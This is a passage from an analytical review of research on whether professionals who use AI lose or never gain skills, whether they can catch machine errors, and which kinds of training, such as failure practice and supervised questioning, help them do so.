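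A third study was set up more like the Polish one and ran for much longer. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, examined a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies from 2021 to 2023, half with AI and half without, matched so that the two patient groups were similar. They tracked whether detection improved or declined as the doctors performed more procedures.

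Doctors' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline over the three years. Those who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced improved at working without it, and those who had started below 25% showed no significant change. This counts against the idea that regular AI use soon erodes skill. But three years of ordinary practice may have improved the doctors, which could hide some harm from AI. The study excluded colonoscopies by novices, so it offers no evidence about trainees.

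*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, reports that doctors found more large adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer in the rooms without AI. It suggests that the software distracts doctors with trivial growths. But the study did not assign patients at random, so more patients with cancer may have gone to the rooms without AI. The comparison is about how well doctors work with AI, not whether they lose skill, but it is a reason to measure more than the overall detection rate.

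### What learners fail to learn

Experiments with learners avoid many of these problems because researchers can randomly assign who uses AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers, most with several years' experience, two tasks that required a Python library they had never used. The participants had up to 35 minutes, and half could ask an AI assistant capable of writing the complete solution. All of them then took a quiz on the library without AI.

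The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI 67%, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from small to very large. The AI group did not finish significantly faster, partly because some members spent much of their time writing questions to the assistant. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that the gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

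The experiment is direct evidence for a small form of never-skilling. Shen and Tamkin attribute the unaided group's advantage to running into errors and fixing them without help. But the quiz came immediately after the tasks, and the AI group might have caught up after another month of using the library.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. One group solved problems with a chatbot and the other worked unaided. In the experiments on fractions, the researchers had given the chatbot the answers. After 10 to 15 minutes, they removed the chatbot without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. People could skip a problem, and their pay did not depend on their answers.

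| Experiment | People analysed | Solved (AI group) | Solved (unaided group) | Skipped (AI group) | Skipped (unaided group) | Effect on solving, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but people in the AI group could meet that requirement by copying answers. Weak participants were therefore more likely to remain in the AI group. The second experiment based exclusions on a test taken beforehand without AI, and its effect was less than half as large. This experiment is the most trustworthy of the three, and its confidence interval runs from 0.03 to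 0.36 standard deviations, so the true effect may be very small.

These experiments also provide little evidence about whether adults lose established skills. People in the unaided group had just practised on a dozen similar fraction problems, while many in the AI group had not, so missed practice explains part of the gap. The experiments do show how quickly people can miss out on practice when a machine does the work, which is how never-skilling would begin. We don't know whether the effect lasts a day or builds up over a three-year training contract.

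### Ways of using AI that preserved learning

Not everyone who used AI learned less. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their participants' screens and identified six ways of using the assistant. In three of them, people had the assistant write the code, relied on it more and more, or kept asking it to fix their errors. Their average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 39%. In the other three, people asked for explanations along with the code, asked only about concepts, or had the assistant write the code and then worked to understand it. Their average scores ranged from 65% to 86%, about the same as the group without AI or better.

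Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their second experiment. The 61% of AI users who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems unaided. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, close to the 77% in the group without AI. The few who had access to the chatbot but said they had not used it solved 89%.

The participants chose how to use the AI, and the more curious or capable ones may have chosen differently, so these results don't establish that professional bodies should tell trainees to ask for explanations. The groups in the second experiment had similar scores on the earlier test, which makes such a difference less likely, but that test had only three easy questions. Shen and Tamkin had about four people for each pattern of use.

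Randomly assigning how people use AI provides a stronger test. Liu and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which high school students practised mathematics with GPT-4 and then did worse without it. A tutoring version that guided students towards the answer partly prevented this harm. This supports giving trainees software that withholds the answer at first, rather than relying on them not to ask for a complete draft.

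### Lost skill or less effort

People may do worse without AI because they have lost a skill, or because they try less hard when it is off. A missed polyp is just as bad for the patient either way, but the remedies differ. Practice can rebuild a lost skill, but it would do less for a doctor who can still find polyps and has got used to waiting for the software to point them out.

Three months seems too short for doctors with decades of experience to lose much skill. Osmani wondered whether the Polish doctors had instead changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and focused without it. They cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. A loss of skill cannot explain that result, because expecting help was enough to produce it. They also cite a study in which doctors' eyes moved less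 across the colonoscopy image when AI was on.

Liu and colleagues' participants skipped more problems after losing the chatbot, which also suggests less effort. But skipping explains only part of the difference. In the second experiment, the AI group solved 79% of the problems it attempted and the unaided group 83%. In all three experiments, most of the gap remains when skipped problems are left out. The AI group may have learned less from practice, or put less care into the problems it attempted. Participants were paid the same regardless of effort, so a surgeon or lawyer with a career at stake might not give up as easily.

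The evidence of real forgetting comes from people who relied on automation for much longer. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, so trying harder would not have helped. Airline pilots similarly struggled with navigation methods they no longer practised.

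Effort therefore probably changes faster than skill. Attention can slip within minutes, while unused knowledge fades over months or years. The Polish doctors used AI for three months and the Norwegians used it for 69 to 312 colonoscopies, which is long enough to reveal a change in habits but may be too short to reveal a loss of knowledge.

Not every tool that takes over mental work leaves people less capable. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills, but also a study that linked habitual use of satellite navigation to a steeper decline in spatial memory. A calculator leaves the student to decide what to calculate, whereas a chatbot can do the whole assignment. Margondai and colleagues accept that this difference might make generative AI more harmful, but they consider that a hypothesis with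 little support so far.

### A study that would settle the question

Budzyń and colleagues called for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. But any skill lost while using AI in the first period would carry over into the second. Doctors who began with AI would perform worse in their period without it, and some of that harm would appear in the results as a benefit of AI. A better design would assign some doctors to use AI for two or three years and others to work without it throughout.

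The researchers would need to test every doctor without AI at the start and every six months on recorded colonoscopies with known polyps, to measure what the doctor can do when alert. They would also need to switch the AI off on randomly chosen working days and record both detection and withdrawal time. If doctors who used AI did as well as before on the recordings but worse on ordinary days, the cause would be reduced effort. If they did worse on both, they would probably have lost skill. Following them for a few months after the AI was withdrawn would show how quickly they recovered.

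Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 24%, researchers would need about 1,900 unaided colonoscopies in each group, even if all the doctors were equally good. But the experienced Norwegians' detection rates ranged from 12% to 37% before they used AI. With that much variation, the trial would need many more colonoscopies and dozens of doctors, with a reliable starting measurement for each doctor.

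Testing for never-skilling needs a separate trial with trainees. Some would use AI from their first day, and others only after reaching a set standard without it. At the end, examiners who did not know which group each trainee was in would test everyone without AI. A law firm could run a smaller version by having half its trainees draft one type of document without AI for six months. All the trainees would then take an unaided drafting test, marked by someone outside the firm, which would show whether those who used AI had learned less.

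## Does a practitioner need the unaided skill in order to check?

Lost skill matters most if it also makes a practitioner worse at spotting the machine's mistakes. People who worry about deskilling usually assume that it does. Their argument runs like this:

1. Practitioners who use AI for a task get less practice at doing it themselves.
2. With less practice they become worse at the task, or never learn it.
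3. Someone who cannot do the task well cannot reliably tell whether the machine has done it well.
4. Long use of AI therefore lowers the catch rate.

Few people dispute that AI reduces practice, and the colonoscopy studies have tested whether this weakens skill, with mixed results. The link from skill to checking gets much less attention, although the argument that AI use weakens checking depends on it. If people can judge work they cannot do, a profession could let a skill fade and still have competent checkers.

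### Where judging takes the same skill as doing

A practitioner can check some work without being able to do it unaided. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,633 takes most people a long time, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 is right. Similarly, a practitioner can check that a citation exists by looking it up, or re-add a surveyor's cost estimate in a spreadsheet.

Practitioners most plausibly need the unaided skill when the only way to check an answer is to work it out themselves. Sánchez uses this idea to explain why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with diagnosis. A radiologist can easily inspect a spot that software has marked on a mammogram, but checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. He calls this explanation a hypothesis because no trial has tested it.

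Inspecting the marks that software puts on a mammogram catches only false alarms. If the software misses a tumour, there is no mark to inspect, and the radiologist has to search the whole image unaided. The same tool can therefore make some errors that take little skill to catch and others that take all the skill of reading a mammogram without it.

Valuation is similarly mixed. A surveyor can confirm from public records that three houses sold for the prices the software lists. But deciding whether those were the right houses to compare, and how much to deduct for a busy road, is most of the work of valuing a house. The experiments on this question come from medicine, so they apply to valuation or legal argument only by analogy.

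### Radiologists and a machine that was sometimes wrong

In the clearest experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast findings, which helps to decide what happens to the patient next. With each mammogram, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had chosen. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

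| Radiologists | Number | Right category when the suggestion was correct | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced group had read mammograms for an average of five months, according to Diagnostic Imaging. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study. When the AI's suggestions were correct, the two groups' results were almost the same. A hospital that looked only at results from a system that was working well could not have distinguished the two groups.

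When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, as one would expect if checking depends on skill. But the very experienced radiologists still chose the wrong category more than half the time, on a task they had done for years, so skill alone did not prevent errors.

The figures also show how often radiologists rejected good advice. When the suggestion was correct, a wrong answer meant that the radiologist had overruled it, so the false overrule rate was 18% to 20% in all three groups. More experienced radiologists caught more of the machine's errors but overruled its correct suggestions almost as often. Following every suggestion would have given the right answer in 28 of the 40 test cases. At the rates in the table, an inexperienced radiologist would get about 25 right and a very experienced one (15 years)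 between 28 and 29, which is almost no better than the machine alone. The scoring was strict, since choosing the neighbouring category counted as an error.

Dratsch and colleagues did not report how the radiologists did without any suggestions, so the experiment did not measure unaided skill. Some of the 12 mammograms may simply have been hard to read. Sánchez adds that real systems are wrong far less often than the one in the experiment, and that no patient depended on the answers. The 45.5% figure for very experienced readers comes from only five people and 60 readings.

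### Trainees and experts under wrong advice

Three other experiments have compared people with different amounts of training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Ten residents were in their first three years, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth and had completed a breast imaging rotation. About half the estimates each resident saw were wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points.

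In the preprint *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians whether to refer children for an autism evaluation. Each read four real records, two of them with software that underlined relevant behaviour and suggested a diagnosis. About half the clinicians had completed their medical training.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery), once with AI and once without. Some of the AI's marks were false alarms.

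| Study | Measure | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Right management, correct estimate → wrong estimate | 77.3% → 45.3% | 90.7% → 89.3% |
| Leroy and colleagues | Right decision, correct suggestion → wrong suggestion | 68.8% → 0% | 56.3% → 66.7% |
| *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* | Scan rated unremarkable, no AI → false alarm | 63.3% → 23.3% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

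All three results are in the same direction as Dratsch's, but the autism result is very weak. The 0% comes from four decisions and the 66.7% from six. Trainees who tossed a coin would get all four wrong one time in 16. The researchers had also left a sentence stating the diagnosis in one child's notes. The software suggested the opposite, and two of the six clinicians who saw its suggestion decided correctly, compared with three of the six who read the same notes without it.

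The advanced residents in the breast study were not yet specialists, but they resisted wrong advice far better than the veterans in Dratsch's study. Their task was probably easier, because the written cases already described what was on the scan and many of the wrong estimates were off by a wide margin. They could also tell when to distrust the AI. On a scale of 1 to 5, their median confidence in its estimates was 5 when the estimates were correct and 1 when they were wrong. For the early-stage residents, the medians were 4 and 3.

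Residents sometimes made the wrong decision even after recognising the problem. In 19.4% of the cases they had put in the right category despite a wrong estimate, they still chose the management that the estimate implied.

The aneurysm and autism studies also tested people without AI, and the groups performed almost equally. In the autism study, trainees got 65.0% of decisions right and trained clinicians got 68.2% right. If unaided skill were all that mattered, the groups should have resisted wrong advice about equally well. The tests may have been too small to detect a real difference in skill, but experience may also give people something else that helps, such as the confidence to disagree.

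### Having the skill and using it

Sánchez describes a small study that measured people's unaided skill and how well the same people checked AI output. Ten readers from the British breast screening service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with it. The rate was lower with AI because the readers failed to use their skill, not because they had lost it between the two readings.

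It helps to split the catch rate, h, into two parts. Let s be the share of the machine's errors on which the practitioner would have been right alone. Let t be the share of those on which the practitioner still reaches the right answer after seeing the machine's. If people never catch an error they would have made themselves, then

h = s × t

For the screening readers, unaided skill (s) was about 71% and the catch rate (h) about 39%, so they held on to about 55% of their correct answers (t). If AI use cut their unaided skill by a fifth, the same relative fall as in the Polish colonoscopy study, s would drop to 57% and the catch rate to about 31%. If they instead kept their skill and held on to 85% of their correct answers, the catch rate would rise to about 60%. On these figures, getting readers to use their skill would raise the catch rate by more than that loss of skill would lower it.

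The calculation is rough. It uses medians from ten readers and a test with unusually many AI errors. It also treats skill and independence as separate, but a reader who has lost skill may defer more readily, which would lower the catch rate further. And s is not a strict upper limit, because people sometimes recognise a mistake in someone else's work that they would have made themselves.

People also defer to human experts. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

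### Why experience is a poor measure of current skill

These experiments grouped people by years of practice or stage of training. To study deskilling, they would have had to compare people with the same experience but different use of AI, such as two radiologists with 15 years' experience, one of whom has spent the last five using AI. None of them did. The veterans in Dratsch's study had probably done most of their reading without modern AI, so their results show how experts check before any deskilling.

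People with years in a job may still lose the ability to do parts of it, like the airline pilots who could no longer navigate well by radio beacon. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* makes the related point that doctors' expertise varies within their own practice. A clinician with decades of general experience may know very little about one unusual presentation, and may be hardly better placed than a trainee to notice when software gives a wrong answer about it.

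The comparisons between novices and experts are therefore better evidence about never-skilling than about deskilling. A trainee who relies on AI from the start and never gets beyond the level of an early-stage resident will probably keep checking like one. Applying the same results to deskilling means assuming that an expert whose skill has faded checks like a novice. That may be wrong, because he may still be confident enough to disagree with the AI even though he is right less often than he used to be.

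### Checking as a separate skill

People often judge work they could not have produced. An editor can see that a chapter drags without being able to write a novel. If the same is true of machine output, professions could teach checking directly, including how to sample outputs, test whether a figure is plausible, look for a system's known faults and compare its answers with other sources. Practitioners would need to know the field, but not to master every task the machine does for them.

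Some failures support this view because no amount of clinical skill would expose them. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used the model before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not detect the pattern without records and statistics.

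The advanced residents offer more modest support, since they resisted bad advice before they became specialists. The mastery needed probably depends on the task. A completed rotation seemed to be enough for written cases, but it may not be enough for reading the images.

The view is weakest when the error is an omission. A lawyer needs much of the knowledge required to draft a contract in order to notice that it lacks a clause this client needs. Similarly, the editor would probably miss an error in a physics textbook, however well she edits.

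Medical societies have not treated the ability to check AI output as a substitute for the ability to do the work unaided. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends training that maintains hands-on judgement, critical appraisal of AI output and periodic practice with the AI off. *Artificial intelligence in echocardiography*, from the British Society of Echocardiography, warns that people who are not actively engaged may overlook the system's errors, and that easy access to AI may make people who know little about the subject overconfident. These are expert opinions, and neither society tested whether people can learn to check the work without learning to do it.

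Even if practitioners can check machine output without fully mastering the unaided skill, trainees would still have to reach the partial mastery that checking needs. Someone who has never read a scan alone has no view of their own to compare with the machine's output. Teaching checking as a skill might shorten the period of unaided practice, but is unlikely to replace it.

### The study that is missing

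No known study has measured what share of AI mistakes the same practitioners caught before and after long use of AI. Sánchez searched four databases for, among other things, studies of doctors' unaided performance after exposure to AI. On that topic, his selective review included only the Polish study, which did not test how many of the AI's mistakes the doctors caught.

In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over about six months. They conclude that the hard part of working with AI is shifting from producing answers to verifying them. But the surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, with people joining and leaving between them, and the study had no comparison group or statistical testing. It is therefore less useful for answering this section's question than it first sounds.

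The reported fall in accuracy, from 95.2% to 47.8%, is between the easiest and hardest of four mathematical problems, so it does not show that anyone got worse over time. The evidence on verification is people's own confidence that they could prove an answer correct, and it comes only from those who had used ChatGPT on the problem. The study is a reason to measure properly how well people check answers, but it supports little else.

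The closest thing to a before-and-after test is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), in which 67 lay people judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new ones alone.

Accuracy right after using the chatbot was 15.3 percentage points lower in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline was in spotting fake news, while people recognised real news as well as before. Accuracy before using the chatbot in each session fell by only 6.8 points, which could easily have been chance (95% confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7). Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or tiredness explains part of the difference between the two declines. The study had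 no group without AI, so boredom with the task could also have contributed. The researchers had also removed every item the chatbot got wrong, so participants had no chance to catch its errors.

A study of practitioners could build on a long randomised trial of unaided skill in which some radiologists use AI and others work without it. At each test, both groups would read one set of stored scans alone and check AI output on another. The researchers would plant false marks and missed tumours in that output. They would record each radiologist's unaided accuracy, how often they caught the planted errors, and how often they overruled the AI when it was right. The AI in the test should be new to both groups, because radiologists who use the same AI every day would benefit from knowing its usual errors, which could hide a loss of skill.

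A third group would use AI at work but also read some scans without it every week. This group matters most because it would show whether maintaining the unaided skill also maintains the ability to check AI output. Without this group, a decline in both abilities among AI users might mean only that some people had stopped trying.

If a hospital refuses to withhold AI from anyone, researchers could instead vary how easy it is to call up. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) did this with logic puzzles in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, and found that people asked for help more often when it was easier to get. They also found that people later did worse alone than their performance with AI suggested, so a hospital would still need to test people without AI.

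Using an assistant may also improve unaided skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites an experiment with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 60% to 50%, a study would need to show each group about 390 planted errors. If one output in 50 contained an error, each group would have to review about 19,500 outputs, or nearly 500 for each of 40 radiologists. The required number would probably be higher because radiologists differ in ability.

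If unaided accuracy and the catch rate both fell in the ordinary AI group but not in the group that practised, that would strongly support the idea that checking depends on unaided skill. If practice preserved unaided accuracy but the catch rate still fell, the radiologists would have kept the skill but stopped applying it to the machine's work. If unaided accuracy fell but the catch rate did not, that would show that checking is a largely separate skill, at least for reading scans.

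## Does training help practitioners catch machine errors?

If checking is partly a separate skill, professions may be able to teach it directly, in a classroom, on a simulator or during ordinary work. To test this, researchers have to compare how many machine errors people catch after the training with how many similar people catch without it. The best-known trial of doctors trained in AI did not make that comparison.

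### Doctors who had taken a course

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint from the group that later tested traffic-light cues, reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write instructions for them, and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

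Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors put the right diagnosis at the top of their list in 90.5% of cases when the recommendations were error-free and 76.1% when they contained planted errors.

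These averages understate the harm each error did, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If both groups did equally well on the sound ones, the second group got the diagnosis right in only about 62% of cases with a planted error. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the errors probably reduced accuracy among the doctors who read them by more than this estimate suggests.

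The trial shows that doctors can take a fairly long course on AI and still be misled. It cannot show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have got 40% of the faulty cases right, which would make the course very effective, or they might have got the same 62% as the trained doctors. The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 participants, while the results cover 44, but six missing people are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

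Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial found only that people make worse decisions when they receive wrong facts, whether from a chatbot, a textbook or a colleague. The trial cannot rule this out because it had no group that received the same errors from another source. The experiment Sánchez cites supports their objection, since wrong advice did similar harm whether doctors thought it came from AI or from a human expert.

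If doctors are too trusting of advice in general, practice in checking any advice against the facts of the case may help them more than lessons on how language models work. Machine errors would still be just as dangerous, since one faulty system can mislead every doctor in a hospital.

### Trained doctors with and without a model

An earlier trial by the same group tested the effect of using a language model, not of training, because all the doctors in it were trained. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 60 doctors in Pakistan trained in AI and were then randomly assigned to diagnose written cases with a language model or with conventional resources only. Of the 58 who finished, those with the model averaged 71.4% and those without it 42.6%. The adjusted difference was 27.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22.8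 to 32.2). The two groups took about the same time.

In the American trial by Goh and colleagues, access to a model raised scores by only 2 points, and many of those doctors had hardly used one before. The larger gain in the Pakistani trial does not show that training helped, because both Pakistani groups had been trained. The 27.5 points measure the value of having the model, and could have been the same if the course had taught nothing. The American doctors also scored 74% without a model, which left far less room for improvement.

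The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the trained doctors who used it. Even after training, the doctors rejected or failed to use much of its correct advice.

Comparing the two Pakistani trials raises further doubt about how much the planted errors hurt. Doctors who received them still averaged 73.3%, while trained doctors with no model scored 42.6% in the other trial. The comparison is loose because the cases may not have been equally hard. But the trial with planted errors had no unaided group, and advice that was wrong half the time may still have been better than none.

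### What lessons and warnings achieve

Research on students has not settled whether short lessons work. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that an AI literacy lesson improved how students used a language model in a science task. It also cites a 2025 preprint in which a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce students' reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

Courses often look more effective when students rate their own ability. In *Integrating Generative AI Into Clinical Reasoning Education for Medical Students*, 139 fifth-year students rated their own AI literacy before and after a course, and their average score rose by nearly one standard deviation. The increase may reflect real learning, but doctors are poor judges of their own competence, and students who feel more able to evaluate AI may only have become more confident in their evaluations.

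The simplest form of training is a warning. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings against a comparison group in three experiments with 616 people, who classified images of tissue samples for an invented disease. Most had AI advice for 60 images and then classified 25 more without it. The AI made the same kind of mistake throughout.

People told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time were less likely to follow its bad suggestions than people told it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements mean the same thing. They were also less likely to repeat the AI's mistakes when they worked alone, a small example of preventing mis-skilling. A general warning about errors and bias also reduced this repetition of mistakes. But in the last experiment, people who received the warning and AI advice still made more errors than people who had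 no AI advice.

In an earlier study with a similar task, Vicente and Matute found that people could classify the samples well without help, so a warning could remind them to use an ability they already had. It would do much less for a trainee who cannot read the scan.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The warning experiments are consistent with this, because the warnings reduced the problem but did not remove it. Dietrich Manzey, who co-wrote the review, was then testing a more promising method, which is to let people see the machine fail.

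### Practising with a machine that fails

Manzey's group in Berlin used a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. An automated aid raises an alarm when something breaks, diagnoses the fault and proposes a repair. The operator has two other small tasks to do at the same time, but can check the diagnosis by clicking to reveal gauges and graphs, each visible for ten seconds.

In the group's first experiment, some participants saw the aid give false diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported nothing wrong.

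In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey told all 23 participants, who were engineering students, that the diagnostic aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, half of them also encountered two faults for which the aid raised no alarm. In the test, the aid missed two more faults and finally gave a false diagnosis.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey ran a similar test on 88 engineering students in *Misuse of automation*. They also warned everyone, and half the students received a false diagnosis from the aid early in the session. The aid then gave between 5 and 20 correct diagnoses before another false one.

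| Error in the test | Only warned | Had met a failure | Kind of failure met | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% | Missed alarms | Bahner and colleagues |
| Overlooked the next missed alarm | 22% | 18% | Missed alarms | Bahner and colleagues |
| Followed a false diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% | Missed alarms | Bahner and colleagues |
| Followed a false diagnosis | 20% | 5% | False diagnosis | Reichenbach and colleagues |

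These experiments compared practising on an aid's failures with being warned about them, and a short course on AI's limits provides roughly that kind of warning. Practice worked better, but only against the kind of failure people had practised on. Students who had learned that the aid could miss a fault still trusted its diagnoses as much as other students did. By analogy, a radiologist who trained on the software's false marks might be no better at finding tumours it missed, and a lawyer who trained on invented cases might still overlook a real case that the AI left out.

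In the experiment with missed alarms, the warned students caught up with those who had practiced once they had seen a single real failure, so practice helped mainly with the first failure. That benefit is still valuable in a clinic, where the first failure affects a patient.

Reichenbach and colleagues also measured how long the effect lasted. People's trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they kept checking. Over two hours, those who had seen a failure checked 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, without taking measurably longer. However, two hours is short compared with the weeks that a practitioner using reliable software may go between failures.

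Only 11 of the 88 students followed the final false diagnosis, so the difference between 20% and 5% is uncertain. Of those 11, six had not looked at every necessary reading, four had looked at them all but could not correctly recall what they saw, and one knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway. A log of what people opened would therefore have shown a complete check in five of the 11 cases.

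Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report that 21% of people were misled in one of their group's earlier experiments and 75% in another. Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only students who had passed a test of finding faults without the aid, which may help explain why so few of their participants were misled. If so, failure practice may work best for people who already have the unaided skill, but nobody deliberately varied that skill.

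### Faulty answers in the classroom

Teachers can easily recreate this practice by giving students AI answers that contain mistakes. Students need it, because in a study cited by Abdulnour and colleagues, more than a third of advanced medical students missed a language model's wrong answers to clinical cases.

In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to receive correct AI explanations, misleading ones or none. The misleading explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, and the correct ones did not significantly improve them. The students were not reliably more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones. An exercise that only exposes novices to plausible mistakes could therefore teach them those mistakes, unless a teacher corrects them afterwards.

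Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and cannot do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. The chatbot made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate, and the weakest students gained most. Students whose accuracy changed, for better or worse, reported being more influenced by the AI than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. They could tell that the AI had changed their minds, but apparently not whether their answers had improved.

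Everyone attended the lecture, so the exercise does not show whether the lecture helped. It is useful in practice because a teacher can show each student the answer they gave up. Hayden and colleagues recommend a debriefing led by teaching staff. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the work of mammography researchers who similarly want teaching based on cases where the reader and the AI disagreed, and training on the common ways AI fails.

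### Supervision with DEFT-AI

Much professional training consists of a senior person questioning a junior one about a real case. Abdulnour and colleagues adapt this to AI in a method called DEFT-AI, which stands for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation on AI use. Suppose a junior doctor has used a chatbot to work out why a patient is breathless. The conversation might run as follows:

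1. **Diagnosis.** The supervisor asks what the junior doctor thinks is wrong, how they reached that view, and what they asked the chatbot.
2. **Evidence.** The junior doctor gives the findings for and against the diagnosis, and any reason to think the chatbot is reliable on this kind of question.
3. **Feedback.** The junior doctor reflects on their own reasoning, and the supervisor points out what it missed.
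4. **Teaching.** The supervisor draws out a general lesson, such as which conditions a doctor must rule out first.
5. **Recommendation on AI use.** They agree how the junior doctor should use AI next time, for example only after writing down a diagnosis.

A supervisor could usefully ask a trainee lawyer the same questions about a draft contract. The trainee would have to give reasons that the machine's answer does not contain, and the supervisor would find out if the trainee had none. The method also works on ordinary cases, so nobody has to invent faulty answers.

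The method's weakness is that it depends on the supervisor. A supervisor who cannot do the task unaided may accept a fluent but wrong explanation, and a busy supervisor may skip the conversation when the answer looks right. Abdulnour and colleagues described the method in a review article on medical education, but it still needs a trial that counts the errors trainees catch.

### Planting errors in live work

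Airport security uses continuous training. Officers who screen baggage by X-ray almost never see a real bomb, and people who rarely see a target become less willing to report one. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The officer decides whether the bag is safe, then learns whether they found the planted threat.

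Threat image projection shows airport security officers planted threats as they screen baggage X-rays. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe how it is used to measure how well officers detect threats. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, add that airports also use it to improve detection. Its use for measurement is better established, because an airport can count how many planted threats its officers find. Real threats are too rare to measure how well officers detect them, or to show whether the training helps officers find more of them.

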